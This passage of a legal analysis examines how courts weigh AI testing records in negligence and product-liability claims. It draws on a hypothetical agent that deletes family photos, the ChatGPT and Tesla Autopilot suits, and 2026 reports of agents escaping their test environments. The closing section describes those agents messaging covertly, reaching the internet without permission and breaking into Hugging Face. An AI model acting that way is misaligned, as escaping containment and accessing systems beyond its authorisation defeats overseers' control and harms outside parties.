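The 600 clean runs are much less useful to either side, because they are consistent both with a failure rate of zero, at which the step saves nothing, and with a rate of 0.5%, at which it saves $2 per task. The step pays for itself if the agent fails more than once in 20,000 tasks. The company would need about 60,000 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate was lower than that.

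Each side can dispute the other numbers too. If users habitually click "Delete" without reading the list, the step might prevent only a fifth of the losses, saving 1.6 cents at a cost of 2 cents. Tests with real users could measure how many losses the step prevents, but tests with a simulated user who reads every message could not. The $800 is harder to defend. It might be the fee of a data-recovery firm, but if a court counted only the market value of the photographs, L would be close to zero and the formula would require almost no care.

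The formula can also help determine how much testing is enough. Herbosch argues that developers can stop improving a system once further work would cost more than it is worth. Software with many users may need much more work before it reaches that point. If a test run costs $0.50, another 3,000 runs would cost $1,500 and have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks. Over a million tasks, that fault would cause losses of $800,000.

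Herbosch also warns that no single figure measures performance, because some errors are worse than others. For example, two agents could each sort 10,000 files and make 200 mistakes, but one leaves 200 junk files on the disk while the other leaves 150 and deletes 50 photographs. Both are 98% accurate, so a test report that gives only the accuracy is poor evidence of care.

Jurors don't have to do this arithmetic, and California's general negligence instruction does not mention the formula. Lawyers can use it to explain why a precaution was or was not worth taking. The jury may still decide that no careful company would permanently delete photographs without asking, whatever the cost of that step.

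### What custom and technical standards prove

The company might reply that no other file agent on the market asks for confirmation. Hand rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats without radio receivers missed storm warnings. Some tugs carried radios, but most owners did not customarily provide them. Hand held the owners negligent because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts treat custom as evidence of what careful companies do, but they decide for themselves what care requires.

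Technical standards have a similar role, according to Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, a survey in a Columbia law journal. They searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", and identified 107 relevant cases by reading the results. Complying with a standard almost never settled a case in the defendant's favour, and breaching one was rarely enough by itself to establish liability. Courts usually asked what the standard was supposed to prove, whether it applied to the defendant and the risk in question, and whether it existed at the time.

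The survey is better evidence of how courts reason about standards than of how often standards decide cases, because it covers only reported decisions that discuss the subject, and many cases settle. Its authors gave their summaries and outlines to ChatGPT, which looked for further patterns and drafted the main findings for them to revise. Some errors remain. For example, one footnote appears to merge a Pennsylvania case and a New York case into one Michigan decision. A lawyer should therefore check each case before citing it, but the general finding fits long-established law, including *The T.J. Hooper*.

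A later standard can help show that a safer design was feasible, but it may not be enough to prove what the industry knew earlier. In *Fillingane* (2002), a Mississippi court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. In *Sappington* (2008), a federal appeals court let a claimant use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. If a standards body publishes a rule in 2028 requiring file agents to ask before deleting photographs, the family could cite it to show that asking first was technically possible in 2027. The family would need other evidence to show that the company should have known about the danger then.

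A company's internal rules can also count against it. In the cases that Hurwitz and Lu reviewed, courts treated such rules as relevant but not decisive, and could find a company negligent if it increased the risk by departing from its own safety practice. The waiver proves that the file agent's manager set aside the company's release rule, but not that a reasonable company would have followed that rule. The rule might have been stricter than the law required, and the manager gave a reason for the exception. If the testers then failed to carry out the repeat test, the company's position would be much harder to defend.

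Even a standard that the jury hears about may not help the defendant. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot system, the court let the company rely on an industry classification of driving automation, which it wanted to use to show that Autopilot required the driver's constant supervision. In August 2025, the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

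### State laws that reward testing or compliance

Some state laws give compliance more weight than the ordinary rules do. Hurwitz and Lu describe statutes in Michigan, Texas and Utah under which courts presume that a company is not liable, or that its product is not defective, if the product complied with certain government standards. Claimants can rebut these presumptions. In *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021), a Texas appeals court let a claimant do so with evidence that a federal car safety standard did not adequately protect the public.

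The file agent's maker would struggle to use such a law, because there is no federal safety standard for software that deletes files. NIST, the federal standards agency, publishes the best-known American framework for AI risks, but it is voluntary guidance. Following it would be evidence of care in an ordinary negligence case, though the family could answer that the maker had documented its risk process well and still missed the obvious risk.

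Texas does have a defence for AI developers that test their systems. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids certain intentional misuses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm or crime. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing. It also has one if it discovers the violation through an internal review while substantially following NIST's framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so this defence would not defeat a family's negligence claim.

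Ramakrishnan notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety protocols. A company that follows its published protocol can show the jury what it did, but neither law makes compliance a defence to an injury claim. California separately bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

### A rejected safeguard as proof of a defective design

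US product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a missing screw. A design defect affects every copy of a product. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate warnings or instructions.

States use different tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Under an influential 1998 restatement of the law, the test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the danger.

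California's risk-utility instruction helps claimants because, once the family has proved that the agent's design was a substantial factor in causing its loss, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious the potential harm was and how likely it was to occur, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been.

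A plaintiff can answer most of these questions with a test report. Suppose that, before the launch, the engineers built a version of the file agent that moved unwanted files to the Trash for 30 days. In 200 runs it wrongly removed two folders, and the testers recovered both. According to the report, the change would take a week to finish. Managers rejected the change because customers wanted their disk space back immediately. The family now has evidence of a safer design that the company built before the sale, the time needed to finish it, and its main disadvantage.

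The report does not prove that the agent was defective, since engineers reject many ideas for good reasons. If the Trash version had also corrupted files in 12 of the 200 runs, the report would help the company. But the reason recorded in it is weak, because a customer who needs space can empty the Trash by hand.

Parties can rely less on evidence about standards in US product cases than in negligence cases. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a company can't use compliance with industry standards or government regulations to defend a design under the risk-utility test. The court reasoned that compliance evidence shifts attention from the product's safety to the manufacturer's conduct. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), the Supreme Court of California allowed evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing whether an alternative design was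 feasible and what it would cost.

Courts have not settled whether an AI agent is a product. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot was a product for the purposes of product liability. A Missouri appeals court reached the same conclusion about Lyft's ride-hailing app, but a California trial court decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products. Herbosch expects courts to treat agents as products, although an agent that its developer runs for paying customers looks more like a service.

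Scholars also disagree about how to classify defects in AI systems. Herbosch argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. The family could then win by showing that the agent departed from its intended design, without proposing a better design. Ramakrishnan thinks that faults in a model's behaviour probably don't fit this category, because they affect the whole product line. On the usual definition, Ramakrishnan is right about the file agent, since every customer received the same faulty software.

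### Is negligence the right test for AI developers?

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for claims against developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most agents run. Many other scholars want to replace negligence with strict liability for harm from AI. One reason Ramakrishnan gives is that negligence covers cases that US product liability normally does not, because product liability is limited to products that someone has sold or distributed commercially. For example, negligence can apply if a developer uses an unreleased agent internally and the agent injures an outsider, or if a thief steals a dangerous model from a careless developer.

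Negligence also directs the jury to the company's process. This matters because a model's behaviour emerges from automated training, so there may be no particular design choice to criticise. If the family's real complaint is that 200 test runs were too few, a jury in a negligence case can consider that directly, while a jury in a design case would have to look for an "alternative design". Catherine Sharkey, a leading supporter of product liability for AI, replies that evidence about training data and testing can support a product claim too. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the jury instructions in a product case would distort the jury's view of such evidence.

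Another argument for negligence is that useful models benefit people who never pay for them. Under strict liability, a developer pays for every misuse and may therefore withhold a valuable function, whereas a jury in a negligence case can weigh these benefits. The law professor Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, answers that governments should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not remove the incentive to block a particular function, and that a subsidy for each useful function would be very difficult to administer.

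Ramakrishnan also points out that strict liability can fail to encourage care when an accident would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. The safer way carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer way. Under negligence, the extra care might save the company by helping it avoid liability. Its lawyers can therefore tell its managers that good testing offers some protection. This argument depends on courts being able to recognise good testing.

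One of Weil's two further objections is that negligence focuses on missing precautions, and some dangerous behaviour may be impossible to predict or prevent with current science. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless, and reports finding no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan's answer is reasonable for models that developers know to be risky, but less convincing for a danger that nobody had reason to suspect.

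The other objection is that proving a company tested too little doesn't prove causation. The claimant must also prove that better testing would have prevented the injury. Suppose the file agent's maker never carried out the 200-run repeat test that the waiver required. If the agent fails in 0.5% of tasks, that test would have had a 63% chance of revealing the fault. If it fails in 0.01% of tasks, the chance would have been only 2%, so the missing test probably made no difference. Even if the test had revealed the fault, the family would have to show that the company would have fixed it or delayed the release.

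Ramakrishnan replies that courts often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed a finding of causation where an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened. This could help a family that has clear records of carelessness, but it would help less if the test logs were ambiguous, and some courts are stricter.

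Ramakrishnan concedes that existing negligence law has gaps and proposes two changes. The first is a duty to avoid some economic and emotional harm when an AI system acts in a way that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. The second is a "behavioural malfunction" rule, which would let jurors infer carelessness from clearly flawed behaviour without further proof. If a California court adopted this rule, the runtime log of the deletion might be enough to get the family's claim to a jury, and the company would have good reason to produce its test records in reply. A stronger version of the rule would require the company to prove that it had been careful.

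Herbosch puts more emphasis on developers' ordinary duties. They should warn customers that an agent makes mistakes, consider requiring human supervision where a mistake could do serious harm, and keep accurate logs of the agent's performance, especially if it continues to learn or receives updates. An agent that performs worse than a person or a rival product is not necessarily the result of negligence, because it may still be useful if customers know its limits. The maker of the file agent could rely on this argument only if it had told customers about the failed run, or at least about the danger.

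### Testing schedules in the ChatGPT cases

The lawsuits over ChatGPT show how claimants use evidence about a company's testing. In *Raine*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rushed GPT-4o to market in May 2024, and that employees shortened the safety tests and overrode recommendations to delay the launch. The defendants include ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors whom the lawyers accuse of taking part in or pressing for that decision.

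According to Ramakrishnan's summary of the allegations about the schedule, Altman brought the launch forward to 13 May to beat Google's Gemini by a day, which compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. He also allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. At least six later complaints, all from November and December 2025, contain similar allegations. One of them, *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board although it knew the testing had been cut short. The repetition does not make the allegations more likely to be true, since the lawyers may all be relying on the same accounts.

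The *Raine* complaint supports the allegations with statements from people who worked at OpenAI. The company's preparedness team reportedly admitted that the testing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, resigned within days of the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described a pattern of safety work being rushed to meet shipping dates.

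If genuine, these statements are fair evidence that OpenAI hurried, but weaker evidence that it was careless about suicide. According to the complaint itself, the preparedness team assesses catastrophic risks, so pressure on its schedule does not show that anyone shortened the tests on self-harm. Leike's criticism was about the company's priorities and its support for long-term safety research. Far stronger evidence would be a dated message in which a tester asked for another week to examine long conversations about self-harm, or an original test plan that included such conversations, together with logs showing that nobody ran them.

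The complaint by Edelson PC also alleges that OpenAI removed a safeguard. From 2022, ChatGPT's guidelines allegedly required it to refuse any discussion of self-harm. Five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI published new guidelines in which it instructed the model to give distressed users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation". In a design-defect claim, the old rule could serve as evidence of a feasible alternative.

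That evidence has two weaknesses. The passage the complaint quotes from the old guidelines covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, not all discussion of it. A flat refusal could also leave a person in crisis without help, and a jury would have to weigh that. The lawyers can answer that a safer design would only have to refuse when the model would otherwise give dangerous information.

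In its formal answer of November 2025, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI describes its mental health testing of GPT-4o as "state-of-the-art" and cites its public safety scorecard as proof that the model passed. It adds that it tests each model after release and updates it in response. The scorecard supports OpenAI's claim that it tested the model, but the standard scores for GPT-4o provide little evidence of how it behaves in long conversations.

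No court has yet ruled on whether the testing schedule for GPT-4o was careless. In *Garcia*, the earlier case against the chatbot company Character.AI, the judge allowed the main claims to proceed in May 2025, but at that stage a court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, before a jury could decide whether the company had taken reasonable care.

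## Who can obtain the records, and will a court accept them?

The most damaging document in the file agent case is an engineer's report, written before the release, on the failed test run in which the agent deleted a folder of pictures. The report is stored on the company's server. A jury will see it only if the company still has it when the family sues, the family obtains it, and the judge admits it as evidence.

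Suppose the Californian family brings a class action in a US federal court on behalf of every American customer who lost files. Federal courts can hear such cases if the claims total more than $5 million. A claim over one family's photographs would normally go to a state court, where the rules are similar but not identical.

### Preserving the report

American companies may usually delete old files on a schedule. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if nobody has filed one, it must stop automatically deleting relevant files and tell the staff who have them to keep them. This is known as a litigation hold. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case from 2003 and 2004 that shaped this duty, the court also expected the company's lawyers to check that staff obeyed the hold.

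One angry online review probably doesn't trigger the duty to preserve records, but forty complaints about lost photographs in a month might. A letter demanding preservation, like the one US states sent to OpenAI over agents that had left their test environments, makes it hard to dispute when the duty began.

Besides the report, the family's expert will want the test log behind it, the agent's standing instructions, the exact model version and, if possible, a working copy of the old agent. Some of this may be on the model developer's servers, and the developer has its own deletion schedule. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a tutorial for lawyers and security staff, warns that ordinary engineering choices, such as logging only one request in 100, can ruin a record as evidence. The duty to preserve doesn't help there, because it covers only records that exist.

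A court's preservation order can also be too broad. According to ComplexDiscovery, the parties in the copyright litigation against OpenAI negotiated a narrower arrangement that replaced a broad order to keep data.

### When a log is lost

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to lost electronic evidence if a company had a duty to keep it, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace it. The court's powers then depend on the harm to the other side and on the company's intent.

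| What happened to the test log | What the court may do under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| The company deleted it on schedule, before it had reason to expect a dispute | Nothing |
| Automatic deletion continued after the lawyer's letter, but a contractor has a copy | Nothing, because the family can still get the log |
| Automatic deletion continued, no copy exists, and the loss harms the family's case | Order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the family tell the jury about the loss |
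| The company deleted it to stop the family from using it | Presume that the log was unfavourable, tell the jury to do so, or decide the case against the company |

The penalties in the last row require intent, so even serious carelessness is not enough. Some federal courts used to let juries presume that records lost through negligence would have hurt the party that lost them, but a 2015 amendment ended that practice for electronic records. The family would need evidence of intent, such as a system record showing that a manager manually deleted the failed run's log two days after the lawyer's letter but kept the logs of the 600 clean runs. The EU presumption for undisclosed evidence does not require intent.

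### Recovered crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

Missing machine data can damage a company's case even if someone eventually finds it. In April 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached for his phone, and his car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury saw recovered data that, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict* (2025), showed Autopilot had charted a path directly through the couple. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data from the crash, while Tesla said it made an honest mistake.

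The data was evidence of what the car's software had computed, and the dispute over its absence let the plaintiffs question Tesla's honesty. When Tesla asked the trial judge in August 2025 to throw out the verdict, its lawyers objected to "highly prejudicial but irrelevant evidence" about data preservation, Elon Musk and dissimilar accidents, according to *Tesla challenges $243 million verdict in Autopilot death trial*. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

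The verdict doesn't show how much the data mattered. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a statement by the Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla, notes that the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and still awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Those damages punish conduct, so jurors may have been reacting to how Tesla handled the evidence or, just as plausibly, to how it promoted Autopilot.

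The case is before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment, order a new trial or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a case page by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that also backs Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

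### Requesting the report

At the start of a federal case, each side must identify the documents it may use to support its own position. The file agent's maker would have to list the logs of the 600 clean runs if it planned to rely on them, but not the report on the failed run, which the family would have to request.

A request must seek relevant information and be proportionate to the case. Proportionality depends on factors such as the amount at stake, the burden of the search and which side holds the information. The family could easily justify asking for every test in which the agent destroyed files, but not for every message the company ever wrote about AI. They should also ask how the company configured its logging and how long it kept each kind of record, so that their expert can tell whether a missing entry means that an event did not happen or that it was not recorded.

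The company must also produce records that others hold if it controls them, and control usually includes a contractual right to obtain them. The family can subpoena the model's developer for the rest.

Companies increasingly use AI to search their own files for relevant documents. In June 2026, the court in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* refused to order further checks on such a search because, according to ComplexDiscovery, nobody had shown a specific deficiency in what the company produced. The family would therefore do better to point out that the signoff document mentions a report they never received than to complain about the search software.

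If the company disobeys an order to hand over the report, the judge can treat disputed facts as proved or even decide the case against the company. According to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*, a family in another Florida crash case has asked a state court to decide the case against Tesla, alleging that the company repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests.

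The file agent's maker may object that the report contains trade secrets. This seldom defeats a request, because the judge can restrict who sees the report rather than withhold it. For example, the family's lawyers and expert might read the agent's standing instructions on condition that they show them to nobody else. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court used a confidentiality order of this kind to give a murder defendant's experts access to the source code of DNA analysis software. Embarrassment to the company does not by itself make the failed run a trade secret.

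### Tests that lawyers direct

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. The work-product rule covers documents that a party or its representative prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither covers the report on the failed run, because the engineer wrote it to help decide whether the product was ready and would have written it even if the company had no lawyers. Sending a copy to the legal department doesn't bring the report under either rule.

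Suppose that, after the accident, the company's lawyer hires an outside engineer to find the cause. The engineer repeats the task 100 times and tells the lawyer that the agent deletes pictures whenever they are in a folder called "temp". The company can probably withhold this report, but it cannot withhold the fact that the agent does this. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege protects what people tell a lawyer but not the underlying facts. The family can question the company's own engineers under oath about how the agent treats such folders, and its expert can run the same 100 tests. The family can also still obtain the runtime log, even if the lawyer has a copy.

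A court can override work-product protection if the other side has a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get an equivalent. The family could argue this if the old version of the agent no longer existed, because nobody could repeat the tests. The judge would still protect the lawyer's opinions about the case. The company would lose much of its protection if it called the outside engineer as an expert at trial, because the family could then see the data behind the testimony.

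Data breach cases show how courts treat investigations with both a legal and a business purpose. After a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, the bank's outside lawyers signed an agreement with Mandiant, a security firm that already had a contract with the bank for similar work. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to disclose Mandiant's report, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even without a lawsuit. The retailer Target had run an ordinary investigation alongside a separate one for its lawyers, and in 2015 a court in Minnesota let it withhold most of the lawyers' material.

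Companies have a reason to route sensitive tests through lawyers, because the results may be privileged, but the protection varies from place to place. In the European Commission's competition investigations, privilege covers communications with independent lawyers but not with in-house lawyers, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010). If the AI Office followed the same rule, it could obtain a report to an in-house lawyer that might be privileged in California. An employee who pastes a lawyer's report into a public chatbot to get a summary also risks losing privilege. ComplexDiscovery notes that two American decisions on AI and privilege in 2026, *Heppner* and *Warner v. Gilbarco*, came a week apart and reached opposite results.

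### Authentication and hearsay

Once the family has the report, they must authenticate it by offering enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they claim. This should be easy, because the company produced the report from its own files and its author can identify it. For the test log, an engineer can certify in writing how the software recorded the runs. Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, stresses in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that such a certificate covers authenticity and does not establish that the information is reliable.

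An older rule, 901(b)(9), mixes the two ideas by referring to a process that "produces an accurate result". Some critics want it repealed, but the committee's adviser warned that repeal could have unintended consequences for simple machine output, according to the Texas Law Review essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*.

The company may claim that the family used AI to fabricate a screenshot of the agent's messages. Under a working draft of a new Rule 901(c), the company would have to present evidence of fabrication before the family had to persuade the judge that the screenshot was probably authentic. The committee considering the draft has not yet decided whether courts need the rule. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey in January 2026 had seen a litigant challenge a photograph,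 video or recording as a deepfake.

The next obstacle is the hearsay rule, which restricts the company more than the family. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that its contents are true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't question the person who made it. The engineer's sentence "the agent deleted a folder of pictures" is such a statement. But the rule exempts a party's own statements when its opponent offers them, including what employees write about their work. The family can therefore use the report against the company without calling the engineer as a witness.

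The company can't use that exemption for its own report on the 600 clean runs, so it needs the business-records exception. This covers records that someone with knowledge made at about the time of the events, as a regular part of the business. The family can still keep such a record out by showing that its source or the way the company prepared it is untrustworthy. A routine test report should qualify, but a report the company commissioned to defend itself after the accident probably won't. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a statement that a railway had taken from a train driver after a crash, because preparing for lawsuits was not the railway's business. Routine tests are therefore harder to withhold from an opponent than tests done for a lawsuit, but easier for the company to use in its own defence.

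Raw logs are usually not hearsay because no person made the statements in them. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had automatically placed on a map was not hearsay. The same reasoning would apply to a log entry that records a deletion at 14:03:07.

It may also cover the agent's own explanation of why it acted, which is much less dependable. Suppose the agent wrote to the mother, "I deleted your pictures because I mistook them for temporary files." A model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused its action. Yet no rule squarely prevents an ordinary witness from repeating an AI system's conclusions in court, according to law professor Jeffrey Bellin's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI,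 so that courts could admit some of them under the existing exceptions. Furman considers the hearsay rule a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But the business-records exception already admits statements whose authors never appear in court, so that objection isn't decisive.

### Experts and proposed Rule 707

Jurors can understand the failed run without help, but they need an expert to explain what 600 clean runs imply about the failure rate. Under Rule 702, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient data and on a reliable method, reliably applied to the case. If the company's expert puts the upper bound on that rate at 0.5%, the family can object that the testers used only 20 practice computers, so the runs may not have been independent. The judge could exclude the figure or let the jury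 decide how much weight to give it.

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might avoid it by presenting AI output without an expert witness. Proposed Rule 707 would prevent this by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to AI output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The proposed rule probably wouldn't apply to the file agent's test log, which records events and contains no opinions. But if the company had used an AI model to grade the 600 runs, output classifying every deletion as recoverable might well fall under the rule.

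Rule 707 is not in force. The judiciary published a first draft for comment in August 2025, and most commentators found its term "machine-generated" too broad. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the US Justice Department argued the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already apply. Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

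In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover only "artificial intelligence", require notice to the other side and normally require an expert. In exceptional circumstances, a party could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. According to the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether those tests resembled the case, what records the system keeps or deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have examined the system. These are sensible questions to ask about any evaluation record, even without the rule.

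The committee did not publish the new draft for comment. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the judiciary's Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting, sent the proposal back for further study in June. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* says an October symposium was to consider whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Any revival would need a new round of public comment. On the usual timetable, a draft published in August 2027 could not take effect before December 2029.

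### The safeguard added after the accident

After the lawsuit begins, the company releases an update that requires the user's approval before the agent deletes any photograph. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, the family can't use the update to prove that the old version was defective or that the company had been careless. The rule exists partly so that companies will fix dangers without fear of appearing to admit fault.

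The rule covers only measures taken after the injury. The engineers rewrote the agent's instructions after the failed run but before any customer lost photographs, so the family can tell the jury about that change. In a class action, the same update might come after one member lost files in May but before another lost them in July, so the rule would cover it only for the first member.

The family can also use the update for other purposes. If the company's witness testifies that a confirmation step was technically impossible, the family may show the jury that the company built one within three weeks. Tests run after the accident are different because finding a fault doesn't fix it. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court held that the rule did not exclude a manufacturer's post-crash stress test. A judge might therefore admit the results of the company's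 new tests, unless they are privileged, but exclude the update that followed.

Whether the update is admissible also depends on the court. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability claims. If the family brought such a claim in a California state court, it could use the update as evidence that the agent's design was defective.

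### European courts, seals and timestamps

The German family would have less trouble getting the report admitted. German civil cases have no jury and no general rule against hearsay. Under section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, judges assess the evidence freely and give their reasons in the judgment. French law also allows people to prove events by any means, with some exceptions. In the German family's case, the lawyers would argue about how much the report proves, and the judge might appoint a neutral expert to examine the test log. Obtaining the report is harder, which is why the disclosure rule in the Product Liability Directive matters so much to the family.

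The company may have protected its records with an electronic seal, which links a file to the organisation that issued it and reveals later changes. An electronic timestamp links a file to a date and time. Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, courts can't reject either one merely because it is electronic. "Qualified" seals and timestamps come from providers that meet special requirements. A court must presume that a file with a qualified seal is intact and comes from the organisation named in the seal. It must also presume that a qualified timestamp shows the right time and that the file hasn't changed since. The other side can rebut these presumptions.

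Like the codes that protect a log, neither tool proves that the contents are true. A timestamp of 12 January proves that the file existed by then, but not when someone wrote it or when the tests took place.

A timestamp also can't show that a file is the only one of its kind. Before testing, the company could write three test plans with different pass marks, timestamp them all and later disclose only the one the agent passed. Sending a single plan to an outside reviewer before the first run would make this harder. A qualified electronic ledger, which EU law has recognised since 2024, could also help, because courts must presume that its entries are intact and in the right order. It would reveal the other two plans only if the company had entered them and the family obtained the whole ledger.

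## What have records shown in the disputes over agents that left their test environments?

Lawyers and regulators are already arguing over evaluation records. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into outside systems. The fullest public record concerns OpenAI, whose agents in July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

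OpenAI published much of that record itself. Its statements about its own conduct are admissions, but the claims in its opponents' complaints are allegations until they prove them. By 5 December 2026, no court or regulator had made a finding about the incident.

### The records in order of date

Most of the dates up to August come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. In the table, "claimants" means the states and organisations that have sued, and "control" means OpenAI's ability to restrain its agents.

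| Date in 2026 | Record | Knowledge | Foreseeability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observes agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Helps the claimants, if the team's knowledge counts as the company's | Helps the claimants, because agents had already got out | Helps the claimants, because the restrictions had failed |
| 27 June | A security alert, after which on-call staff advise that nobody has to stop the test | Helps the claimants, because staff had traced the activity to the test | Helps the claimants, though the alert concerned OpenAI's own network | Helps both: the alarm worked, but the test continued |
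| 5–7 July | A second alert, repairs, and the restart of the tests | Helps the claimants, because staff knew that an internal server had been compromised | Helps the claimants | Helps both: OpenAI acted the same day, but agents were online again on 8 July |
| 8–13 July | Logs of the escape and the breach | Helps OpenAI, whose account has staff noticing only on 19 July | Helps neither, since the breach can't show what people could have expected before it | Helps the claimants |
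| 21 July and 26 August | OpenAI's public disclosure and its reports | Helps both: OpenAI admits to early signals but says key leaders did not understand them | Helps the claimants | Helps the claimants on July, and OpenAI on its later improvements |
| 3 August | Preservation letter from 15 states | Proves only that OpenAI knew the states wanted its records | Helps neither | Helps neither |
| September to November | California's subpoena and OpenAI's reply, which the state calls mostly public or redacted | Helps neither until a court examines what OpenAI withheld | Helps neither | Helps neither |

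The decision of 27 June is awkward for OpenAI because its staff had a warning, an explanation and a chance to stop the test. They had found that agents were using an internal server to pass messages and move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the warning among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI's report gives the advice but not the reasons for it. If a note from that day showed that the staff had checked whether the agents could reach the internet and wrongly concluded that they couldn't, OpenAI could argue that it made a reasonable mistake. If the staff wrote nothing, the company will find it harder to prove that anyone considered the risk. A note might also show whether they knew what the other team had seen in May.

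OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the report, that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response were not aware of the message board or of the significance of the agents' communication. Even if that is true, Section 2332 of California's Civil Code treats a principal, such as an employer, as having notice of what its representatives know and should have passed on. This would help the claimants prove carelessness, but it might not be enough under a law that requires a company to have acted "knowingly".

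OpenAI can also dispute causation by arguing that stopping the test in June and repairing the first flaw might not have prevented the breach, because the July escape relied on a separate, previously unknown flaw. The claimants can reply that a careful company would have kept the tests off until it understood what the agents had been doing. They don't have to show that OpenAI could have predicted the particular flaw, because negligence law generally requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable.

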